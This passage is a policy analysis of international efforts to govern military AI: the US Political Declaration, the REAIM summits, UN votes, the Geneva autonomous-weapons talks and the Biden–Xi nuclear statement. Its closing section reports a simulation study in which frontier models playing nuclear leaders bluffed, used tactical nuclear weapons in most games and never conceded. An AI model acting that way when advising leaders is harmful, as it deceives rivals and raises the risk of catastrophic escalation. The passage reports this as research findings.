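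Governments met in private so they could discuss their difficulties frankly. This may have made the talks more useful, but it also means outsiders cannot tell how much progress the groups made or whether any military changed its procedures as a result.

The process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, written in February 2026. Horowitz and Kahn also described the Declaration's help for other militaries that month as work "previously done". The halt is hard to date more precisely because there is no public record of the second plenary or of an announcement ending the process. The new administration opposed international control of AI in general, so the halt does not by itself suggest that commercial models caused it.

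Washington does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement of the Declaration, which has no procedure for withdrawal. A government that loses interest can stop acting on it. Bruun and colleagues note that the UN secretary-general's June 2025 report on military AI still listed the Declaration as an American-led initiative. The administration has also kept some of the language. In the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a UN committee that October, American diplomats claimed to "set the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI." They did not mention the Declaration and called efforts to control AI through global bodies counterproductive.

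Stopping the process is still hard to reconcile with the Declaration, in which each endorsing state promised to "pursue continued discussions among the endorsing States" and to promote the measures in other forums. The Declaration sets no timetable, and American officials may still discuss these matters privately with allies. But the United States convened the meetings and then let them lapse, so it has done little to keep that promise. More recently, American and Russian negotiators removed safeguards from a draft UN text on AI weapons, according to a Washington Post report relayed in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). The lapsed meetings and the removed safeguards are both better documented than any breach of the technical measures, and neither required the Pentagon to buy frontier models.

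### The argument that adoption supports restraint

The Biden administration believed that using military AI and limiting it could reinforce each other. A military that uses AI learns which tests catch real faults and which rules its staff can follow. It can then give other countries working procedures instead of general principles, and it can credibly ask them to accept limits because it already accepts them.

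The 2024 plenary followed this plan. Much of the agenda drew on Pentagon practice. The official who designed the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide to applying its ethical principles, walked delegates through the toolkit. Mallory Stewart, then an assistant secretary of state, said the Pentagon's decade of experience had been "invaluable". She and Mortelmans also stressed that other countries had good ideas too, and Mortelmans cited Ukraine's experience of using AI in war.

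Some experts still think this approach can work. Horowitz and Kahn argue that militaries most want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that many now deploy it under haphazard policies, or none, with little chance to learn from others. Diplomats who only discuss prohibitions may have little to offer these forces. In *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* (Breaking Defense, 2025), three experts from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the administration to develop global standards as part of its competition with China. They said this would also mean working with Beijing.

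Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, told the Senate that the Pentagon should adopt responsible AI faster, or the United States could lose the military superiority that supports the rules-based international order. But superiority helps that order only if the government using it wants to uphold the order. Just Security notes that the Trump administration's National Defense Strategy dismisses the rules-based order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

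Supporters of a treaty objected to the Declaration from the start. An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and saw it as an attempt to undermine negotiations on a ban. If the standard is whatever the United States already does, Washington gives up nothing by endorsing it, and the standard can weaken if American practice loosens.

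The argument about learning from experience is the stronger of the two, but it holds only if someone passes the lessons on. Since 2025 the Pentagon has adopted much more AI, while the main forum for sharing its methods has been inactive. Restarting the working groups would therefore strengthen the argument more than buying more models would.

### One model, two jobs

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform of commercial models, shows how the measures apply to a system with no single purpose. According to a Pentagon statement summarized by Fudan University, more than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months and deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. A clerk might use one of its models to draft letters, and a supply officer might build an agent that orders spare parts. A planning staff might then give the same model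 a list of 300 possible targets and ask it to rank them.

#### Explicit, well-defined uses

Hegseth's contract rule, "any lawful use", sets an outer limit on what staff may do with a model but does not define a use. The Pentagon could still write a narrower list for its own staff, so the rule and the Declaration are compatible on paper. The agent that orders spare parts has a clear purpose, and a short list of permitted office tasks would be enough for the clerk. A chat window with no such list, open to any lawful request, would conflict with the Declaration's measure on defined uses. Stewart saw this difficulty in 2024, when she gave the example of lawyers fined for filing briefs written with ChatGPT that cited invented cases.

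The measure also requires states to design and engineer their systems for the intended functions. Whether using a commercial model meets this requirement depends on what counts as a "military AI capability", which the Declaration does not define. The model alone would fail, because its developer built it for almost any task, but a system combining it with particular instructions, data and software might pass.

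For this reason, a dedicated targeting tool could meet the measure more easily than the office chatbot. The Pentagon could specify that the tool ranks military vehicles in a named area, uses only listed sensors and never ranks people. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy is much less specific. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the strategy's plan for AI decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. A strategy need not define each use, but some document must, and the Pentagon has not published one for target ranking.

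#### Testing

Steene and Jenks explain that testing should become more rigorous as the consequences of failure grow. Fairly light tests are enough for office work, where a bad letter or a wrong order for spare parts wastes only a little time or some money. NSPM-11 requires testing, and if the models on GenAI.mil go through evaluations like Claude's, current policy probably satisfies the measure for this work. The agents are more of a problem because there are hundreds of thousands of them, too many to test rigorously one by one, although the Pentagon could test common types and restrict what the rest can do.

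To test target ranking, evaluators would have to plant the kinds of errors that occur in war. They might label a clinic as a warehouse, or include a week-old image of a convoy that has since moved, then record how high the model ranks each target and whether the officers notice the error. They would have to repeat this whenever the supplier replaced the model. General tests of summarizing or planning would not be enough. No public record shows whether the Pentagon has run tests like these, so its compliance is unproven, but that does not establish a breach.

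#### Senior review

The Declaration requires senior oversight only for military AI applications with serious consequences. These include ranking targets, since the measure covers more than weapons, but not writing letters or, in most cases, managing spare parts.

Steene and Jenks add that senior officials should examine AI capabilities specifically, beyond their general oversight of the defense establishment. An order to adopt AI everywhere would not count as such oversight. Their example of good practice, the review under Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that only recommends targets. The Pentagon may have another senior review for targeting software. If it has none, that gap is the clearest conflict between American policy and the four measures.

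The wording covers the development and deployment of a system but not its use, as Steene and Jenks point out. If senior officials approve a model for office work and the planning staff starts pasting in target lists six months later, nobody has developed or deployed anything new, so arguably nothing triggers another review. The duties to obey the law, take care and train staff still apply, but they leave the decision about the new use to the people who have already begun it. This gap hardly matters for a missile or a mine-finding program, which needs new engineering before it can do a new job, but staff can give a frontier model a new job in an afternoon. Endorsing states could close the gap by agreeing to treat every new high-consequence use as a new deployment.

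#### Switching a system off

The Pentagon can block access to its own platform, and NSPM-11 requires that agencies be able to monitor and correct AI systems. For office work, this largely satisfies the measure. Trump's rule that suppliers must not be able to disable a system doesn't conflict with the measure, because the Declaration makes states responsible for safeguards. Officials may still hesitate to block access to a model once much of the workforce relies on it, as the six-month phase-out for Claude suggests.

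It is harder to know when to switch a model off, because a false sentence in a summary looks like all the others, whereas a drone that flies the wrong way is visibly malfunctioning. If the model is ranking targets, a strike could kill people before anyone notices the error. Steene and Jenks write that safeguards should be more stringent where failures would be more serious, and that the measure also covers unintended results of lawful conduct. A lawyer's approval of a strike is therefore not enough. A better safeguard would be to check each highly ranked target against evidence that the model did not supply, and to suspend the tool after a set number of errors.

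None of the ten measures requires a person to approve each strike. Even when someone does, BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, a summary of a research paper, questions how much that approval means if an AI agent has already chosen the evidence the officer sees. The Declaration calls for training against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation without thinking. Training can make officers more skeptical, but it can't show them what the model left out or give them time to look for it.

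## The REAIM summits and votes at the United Nations

### Who signed at the three summits

The United States led the Political Declaration, but other governments organized the REAIM summits. The Netherlands started them in 2023, South Korea held the second with four co-hosts, and Spain held the third. Officials met there with company representatives, academics and campaigners, and each summit ended with a non-binding text for states to endorse.

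| | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2023 | September 9–10, 2024 | February 4–5, 2026 |
| Outcome document | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Endorsing states | More than 50 | More than 60 | 35 at the close, 40 by late February, 45 by July |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

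The counts for The Hague and Seoul come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Reuters reported from A Coruña that China endorsed neither of the earlier texts, but the RSIS commentary and Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* both list China among the 2023 endorsers.

Totals for A Coruña differ because states kept signing after the summit. When it closed on February 5, 35 of the 85 states present had endorsed the text. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and by July the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45. The late signatures offset only part of the drop in endorsements since the Seoul summit. Ninety-six governments sent representatives to Seoul, according to Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, and nearly two-thirds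 of that number endorsed the summit's text. For A Coruña the proportion is about half, even on the July count.

Norway, the Philippines and Pakistan had not endorsed the Political Declaration by March 2024, but all three endorsed the Pathways to Action, so a text without American backing could still attract new supporters. Ukraine, Finland and Romania also endorsed the Pathways, but Poland and the three Baltic states, which are also near Russia, did not.

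### From principles to procedures

At the 2023 summit in The Hague, governments were still working out what the problem was. An official in Seoul, quoted in Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*, contrasted that year's "shared understanding" with the move toward action a year later.

The states that endorsed the Blueprint for Action, reproduced in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), named the uses of military AI that most needed attention, including AI-enabled weapons and decision support for combat. They accepted that responsibility can never be transferred to a machine and that people must stay appropriately involved in the use of military AI. RSIS (2025) considered the passages on nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance potentially important for later norms. However, the states promised only to keep discussing what the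 measures for testing and national oversight should be.

The Pathways to Action says much more than the Blueprint about what a military should do. Suppose an army wants a language model to suggest which bridges to attack. Under the Blueprint alone, it would keep people involved, review the system's legality and take part in international discussions about testing. Under the Pathways, before any officer used the model in an operation, the army would also consider the humanitarian and operational risks, test the model for this particular job and record that it had passed. It would put its testing requirements into its procurement rules and train officers on the system. It would also keep an audit trail, so that investigators could reconstruct what had happened if a strike went wrong, and update the risk assessment as the model or the war changed.

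These demands fit frontier models better than most of the Declaration does. The states that endorsed REAIM (2026) agreed that AI decision support should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement," and warned that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. They also wanted each system tied to "defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated." Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, issued less than four weeks before the summit, was on paper as compatible with these demands as it was with the Declaration. But testing each use takes time, and the Pentagon wanted to move fast.

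The Pathways still leaves governments plenty of discretion. They need only "consider" risk assessments and share information about their policies "where consistent with national security." Other suggestions include appointing a chief responsible AI officer, exchanging visits and considering arrangements for crisis communication. None of these measures would have required the United States to give up a model or a weapon.

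In the Seoul Blueprint, governments had called it especially crucial to maintain human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the Pathways left this subject out. After Seoul, a commission of experts with a mandate from the Dutch government had recommended a binding agreement on the subject, a permanent forum and a network of experts. RSIS found none of these recommendations in the Pathways, and was unsurprised by the nuclear omission because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. The United States, however, had accepted the Seoul wording. According to Just Security, China had refused the Blueprint mainly because of that wording. China did not sign the Pathways either, although the wording had been removed.

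### Why the United States and China stayed out

The Trump administration does not appear to have explained its refusal publicly. Its closest official statement dates from the fall of 2025, when it opposed a United Nations resolution on military AI. American diplomats wrote in their *Explanation of vote* that the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and that they "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN."

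REAIM meets outside the UN and creates no legal duties, so this objection does not explain what happened in A Coruña. American officials may have seen the summits and the UN resolutions as one effort, since the Netherlands and South Korea used REAIM's ideas in the resolutions they sponsored, and the Pathways mentions those resolutions. This is speculation, though, and what the officials said suggests otherwise.

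Chinese officials spoke at the summit but did not explain why China declined to join the declaration. Li Chijiang, who led the delegation, urged countries to give up their obsession with absolute military advantage, keep weapon systems under human control and support the UN's role. This comes from the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which appears in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. In it, China also commits to both advancing military AI and avoiding an arms race. A preference for the UN might explain the refusal, but REAIM was not a UN process in 2023 either, when China endorsed its first text.

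Commentators guessed at the two governments' motives. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, argued that the United States feared international rules would slow its deployment of AI and erode its technological lead. Jin also thought Washington preferred to write rules with its allies and wanted to keep its intentions on autonomous weapons ambiguous. Jin attributed China's position to the vagueness of "responsible use" and the country's need for room to catch up. Jin thought both governments doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

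Jin's point about deployment is the closest to a claim that the adoption of frontier models is to blame, but it is weak evidence because Jin cites no American official and a Chinese newspaper has reason to describe American motives unfavorably. The explanation also fits any military AI, including drone software that doesn't involve Anthropic or OpenAI.

Hiebert discusses the reported use of Claude in Venezuela and Iran alongside the American and Chinese refusals to join the Pathways, but attributes both America's enthusiasm for such technology and its retreat from agreements to the Trump administration's outlook. If that is right, the United States would probably have refused even if the Pentagon had bought no commercial models. Neither country has officially cited frontier models as a reason for refusing.

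### Why other states hesitated

Several people at the summit blamed the strained relations between the United States and Europe. RSIS attributes the strain to disputes over a possible American annexation of Greenland, the war in Ukraine and the regulation of large technology companies. According to Horowitz and Kahn, such disputes could affect a text on AI because a government that is unsure of its standing in Washington may not want to sign principles that Washington could later oppose. They also report that the American and Chinese delegations were substantially smaller than in Seoul, which would have given other governments less chance to find out what either power would tolerate.

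Worry about Washington does not fully explain why some states stayed away. The allies with the most publicized quarrels with the United States still endorsed the text. These were France, Germany, Britain, Canada and Denmark, which had the most direct interest in Greenland. The worry might have mattered more to Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection. But those four countries had also abstained on a 2024 UN resolution about autonomous weapons that the United States voted for, so their caution about limits on military technology predates the Trump administration's opposition.

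Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the summit process, gave the simpler reason that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those in the earlier texts. Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits, but none wants to limit itself while its adversaries do not. A more detailed document makes this dilemma worse because a promise to test each use before deployment may delay an army by months, while a general promise to be responsible requires very little of it.

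The summit's delay may have made things worse. Spain was supposed to host it in the second half of 2025, and RSIS suggests that governments lost some momentum in the meantime. RSIS rejects the theory that states lost interest because the UN had taken over the subject, pointing out that the same two governments were leading both efforts.

No government is on record as refusing to sign because American forces were using frontier models. The timing also makes this unlikely to have been a main reason, since the summit ended three weeks before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and reports emerged that Claude had supported operations against Iran. Five more states endorsed the Pathways between late February, when RSIS made its count, and July, a period when those events were widely known. The increase is small, but it does not suggest that American conduct was driving governments away from REAIM.

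REAIM's future is uncertain. The Pathways refers to "upcoming REAIM hosts," but the summit ended with no sign of another in 2027, and no government appears to have announced one since. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to keep the summits going with or without the great powers, and to take over some of the training and advice once organized under the Political Declaration. RSIS thinks another summit should spend less time on outcome documents and more on putting safeguards into practice.

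### The votes in the General Assembly

Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on these subjects are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on them in the fall, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The two tallies often differ slightly because a few states change their votes or miss one of the two.

The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed the First Committee on November 1, 2023, by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The United States voted for it. In the full General Assembly, 152 states voted in favor that year and 166 the next, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea introduced a resolution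 on military AI in general, and in 2025 Mexico introduced one on AI in nuclear command systems.

| Subject | Full Assembly, 2024 (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly, 2025 (for–against–abstaining) | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | For in 2024, against in 2025 |
| Military AI in general | Large majority in favor | 167–5–5 | For in 2024, against in 2025 |
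| AI in nuclear command systems | No resolution | 118–9–44 | Against in 2025 |

Belarus, North Korea and Russia were the only states to oppose the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). The United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained both times.

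Few other countries followed the United States. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine had all abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024, but none of them abstained or voted against in 2025. In the fall of 2026, the First Committee approved another resolution on the subject with support from 163 states (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*), almost the same number as in 2023. It is unclear how the United States voted. The American reversal may have reduced American influence, but it did not reduce the number of states willing to vote for restraint. Voting for a non-binding resolution, however, commits them to little.

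#### The American explanation

American diplomats explained their vote on the military AI resolution by arguing that it risked leading toward a global regime with centralized control over a critical technology and over American "warfighters." They said that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. They added that the United States had been the first country to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for military AI.

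The resolution did much less than this suggests. Its main new element was three days of informal discussions in Geneva. A Dutch diplomat told the First Committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint," according to an automatic United Nations transcript. American officials still had reason to expect more to follow. The discussions could lead to a formal working group, according to Just Security. They took place on June 15–17, 2026, and were the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

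The diplomats did not mention frontier models, the Pentagon's suppliers or any particular military use. Their reference to warfighters shows that they wanted to protect military freedom of action, which could include using commercial models. But the objection to UN control went well beyond the armed forces. In February 2026 the United States also opposed a UN scientific panel on the economic and social effects of AI, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). The United States did not need to vote against that panel to protect the Pentagon's use of Claude or Gemini.

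*U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) connects the American vote to Trump's goal of global dominance in AI and to the technology industry's complaints about international controls. The link to Trump's policy is plausible because the diplomats used similar arguments. But Klare offers no evidence that a company asked for the vote.

#### AI in nuclear command systems

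In the nuclear resolution, the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. This demand covers the networks that carry warnings and orders as well as the decision to launch. A state could therefore accept that only a human may order a nuclear strike and still object to the resolution as too broad.

Britain and France voted against the resolution alongside the United States and Russia. Both had promised with Washington in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use, and both later endorsed the Pathways to Action. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, and China was not among the opponents. Nuclear powers' shared interest in keeping outsiders away from their arsenals explains this pattern better than the purchase of frontier models does. Washington's vote was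 ordinary for a nuclear power, so it is weak evidence of whether the Trump administration had abandoned human control of nuclear launch.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The talks with the best chance of producing binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. A group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to complete a set of elements for a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, and a review conference in November would decide what to do with the group's work.

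In early September the experts agreed on a text defining these weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a first step toward talks on a possible treaty. American and Russian negotiators had removed safeguards from the draft. Supporters of a treaty still hoped that the review conference would open formal negotiations, which Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. About 100 states supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

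The conference opened on November 16, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal weakened over the rest of the week. It began as a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate." On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol," a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and overnight it became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.

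At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still said states would negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate," and ninety minutes later the draft contained neither. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to hold more talks a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The agreement keeps all the major military powers in the same process, but it also gives each of them a veto over the result. Governments had already been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

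Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Even in Løvold's account, Russia made the final objections, and none of the specific changes that night came from the United States alone. The Straits Times reports that Russia repeatedly took the floor on Friday, while American and Russian delegates both gathered around the Swiss chair.

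The consensus rule limits how much of the outcome can be attributed to American policy, because Russia could have stopped the negotiations even if the United States had strongly supported them. American support might have left Russia more isolated, and perhaps more willing to compromise, but the United States could not have overruled it.

Military use of frontier models is also an unlikely reason for the American position in Geneva. Campaigners accused the Biden administration of trying to undermine a treaty as early as 2023, before commercial models had a documented role in American forces. The talks concern weapons that find and attack targets themselves, whereas the documented military uses of frontier models are mostly office work, analysis and decision support. According to Hiebert, OpenAI's national security chief has argued that the company's Pentagon agreement keeps its models from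 being built directly into weapons by limiting them to the cloud. If so, a treaty on autonomous weapons would have little effect on that agreement, and makers of armed drones would have much more to lose than OpenAI.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, accused the blocking states of "acting in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers." She may be right about the arms makers, but in her quoted remarks she does not name any company or any wording that a company opposed. No American official quoted in accounts of the conference gave the use of frontier models as a reason.

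Supporters of a treaty may now turn to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations without Russian or American consent. Just Security expected louder calls for this if Geneva produced anything short of a negotiating mandate. This could be awkward for REAIM's sponsors, because states are unlikely to agree to a separate process on military AI in general if the Assembly opens formal talks on autonomous weapons. Decision support, the use for which frontier models matter most, might then have to wait. A treaty written without the main military powers would not bind them, although it could give other governments a standard for judging their conduct.

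### Britain's proposal for the G20

Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants to take up human control of AI there. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia and India, none of which endorsed the Pathways to Action. In a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

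Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself without human direction, so the compact might leave out armed forces. If Britain included them, the Trump administration could not dismiss the proposal as UN control. The administration has said it is willing to discuss military AI outside the UN, and it would have to decide whether that includes making a promise about human control. China would face a similar choice because it told the A Coruña summit that weapons should always remain under human control.

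## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear launch decisions

### How China came to agree

The idea behind the statement dates from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), a paper from the Swedish research institute SIPRI. American officials wanted the other nuclear powers to make the same promise, and Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to do so in early May 2024.

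China was in no hurry to reach an agreement. At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In September, China declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, reportedly because of its passage on nuclear weapons.

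Biden and Xi met again in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before Biden left office, and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had never said this before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a journalist asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how Beijing's position had changed since Seoul. Sullivan replied that he could not speak for the Chinese, but that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and had it now.

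The wording may explain part of the change. The Seoul text covered all actions critical to a nuclear decision, as the 2022 promise did, while the Lima statement covers only the decision itself. China may also have preferred to negotiate a sentence directly with Washington rather than endorse a long document that other governments had drafted. No Chinese official appears to have given either reason. The narrower wording may have made agreement possible, but it also limits what the statement can achieve.

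### What the two governments published

The presidents signed no joint document, and each government published its own account of the meeting. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* presents the two accounts side by side. The Chinese foreign ministry's English version uses the same sentence but with "stressed" instead of "affirmed."

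Apart from that sentence, the accounts differ. The White House added that both leaders had stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner." The Chinese account omits this, along with the American phrases about addressing the risks of AI systems and improving AI safety. An American diplomat who wanted to hold China to a promise about conventional weapons or decision support would therefore have only the American account to cite.

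Neither sentence about nuclear weapons mentions AI, although both appear in passages about it. The presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control, which is weaker than committing to maintain it. They did not define human control, set up a way to verify it, or say what would happen if one side gave it up. The sentence was still new, and the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* called it the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise largely repeated the one from Woodside.

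Sullivan made only modest claims for the statement, saying that countries trying to reduce nuclear risk have to "start somewhere" with basic principles and that human control was a good place to start. He worried about a longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on almost anything in either field, though he did not believe anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, which aims to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with the number and location of a country's weapons. China would have to decide whether to take further steps. Trump's incoming team had given no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward.

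By this account, the statement is close to a confidence-building measure. It required little new from the United States, which had already made a broader promise in 2022. None of the known military uses of commercial models involved ordering a nuclear strike, so Biden did not have to give up any of them. The statement is therefore a poor test of whether the United States can integrate commercial AI into its military while pursuing diplomacy on military restraint.

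### From a warning to a launch order

Suppose an American satellite detects heat that could come from several missiles rising from another nuclear power's territory. Software compares the heat pattern with those of known launches, and a few minutes later a radar picks up objects on a similar path. Officers at a warning center judge whether the attack is real and how large it is. Senior commanders then brief the president and set out the options, which include waiting. The president may have about ten minutes to decide. If the president orders a strike, crews receive the order in code, confirm that it is genuine, and launch.

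The only step the Biden–Xi statement clearly governs is the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system would violate it by issuing the order itself or by launching in response to a warning without a human decision. The statement does not restrict the use of AI in sensors, analysis or advice. It is less clear whether it covers what happens after the order, since one could argue that the decision is complete once the president has given the order and that machines may carry it out.

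The sentence agreed in Lima also leaves open when a human must make the decision. A leader who fears a surprise attack could switch on a system that will fire if certain sensors report explosions and the capital stops responding, then claim that a human made the decision in advance. Most people would probably say that the leader had given up control, since nobody would be judging the actual warning.

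The military could use a frontier model at several points before a launch decision without breaching the statement. While the warning officers study the radar data, a model could translate intercepted messages and summarize whether the other country's leaders seem to expect a war. It could then draft the president's list of options and predict how the other country would respond to each. The model might mistake an exercise for preparations to attack, and its conclusion might reach the president as one line in a short briefing. The president would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would have little chance of finding the mistake.

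The 2022 promise would offer more protection here because it also covers actions critical to informing the decision, so the United States would have to keep a person in control of assessing the attack. The United States could still use the model, and the officer responsible for the assessment could trust it too much.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, wants AI in these earlier steps. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a defense intelligence conference in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. The Lima statement the following month fits this policy, so it would not have required the command to change its plans. Cotton was speaking about AI in general, and there is no clear public evidence that a commercial frontier model has a role in American nuclear command and control.

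The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* points out that AI could give leaders more time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data. More time makes human control more meaningful, so keeping AI out of every step would not necessarily be safer. A program that rules out a false alarm in 30 seconds, when officers alone would need five minutes, could help the president more than it harms human judgment.

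The benefit depends heavily on the task. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists several features of lower-risk uses, including low stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for judging the output and a way to isolate the system if it fails. Using a language model to search maintenance manuals at a missile base would meet most of these criteria. Using it to judge whether an attack is under way would involve high stakes and probably leave too little time for human review. Its performance would also be hard to evaluate, because no country has records of real nuclear missile attacks to test the model against.

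Neither government can readily check what the other has done. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify that humans control each other's nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers agreements to limit AI in this field unlikely because verification would remain daunting "even with highly intrusive inspections." An inspector could confirm that a launch console has two keys and two chairs, but would find it much harder to learn whether an AI model had written the assessment that led officers to turn the keys.

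Military use of commercial AI could therefore reduce trust in the statement even if the United States keeps to it. A Chinese official who reads that American staff used Claude to help select conventional targets cannot rule out that a similar model helps assess nuclear warnings. American officials face the same uncertainty about China. Such doubts could plausibly weaken American diplomacy on military restraint, but no Chinese official is known to have questioned the Lima statement on these grounds.

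AI can also increase nuclear danger when it is used outside warning and launch systems. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats AI in non-nuclear weapons, and AI's effect on a country's ability to strike back, as nuclear risks in their own right. If AI helped one side find the other's submarines or mobile missile launchers, the other might fear losing them in a first strike. It could respond by building more missiles or by planning to fire earlier, which would leave its leaders less time to decide. Good launch decisions would then be harder to make, even with a human in control of every one, as Biden and Xi agreed.

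### Frontier models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor at King's College London, tested how frontier models behave in a leader's place. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modeled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

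In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and the action could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through diplomatic pressure and conventional war, to full strategic nuclear war. The models saw the options described in words, without numbers to rank them. Payne also imitated accidents by having the simulation occasionally replace a model's action with a more aggressive one and tell only that model.

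At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, a model threatened strategic nuclear strikes. Full strategic war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation that a simulated accident turned into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only about a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

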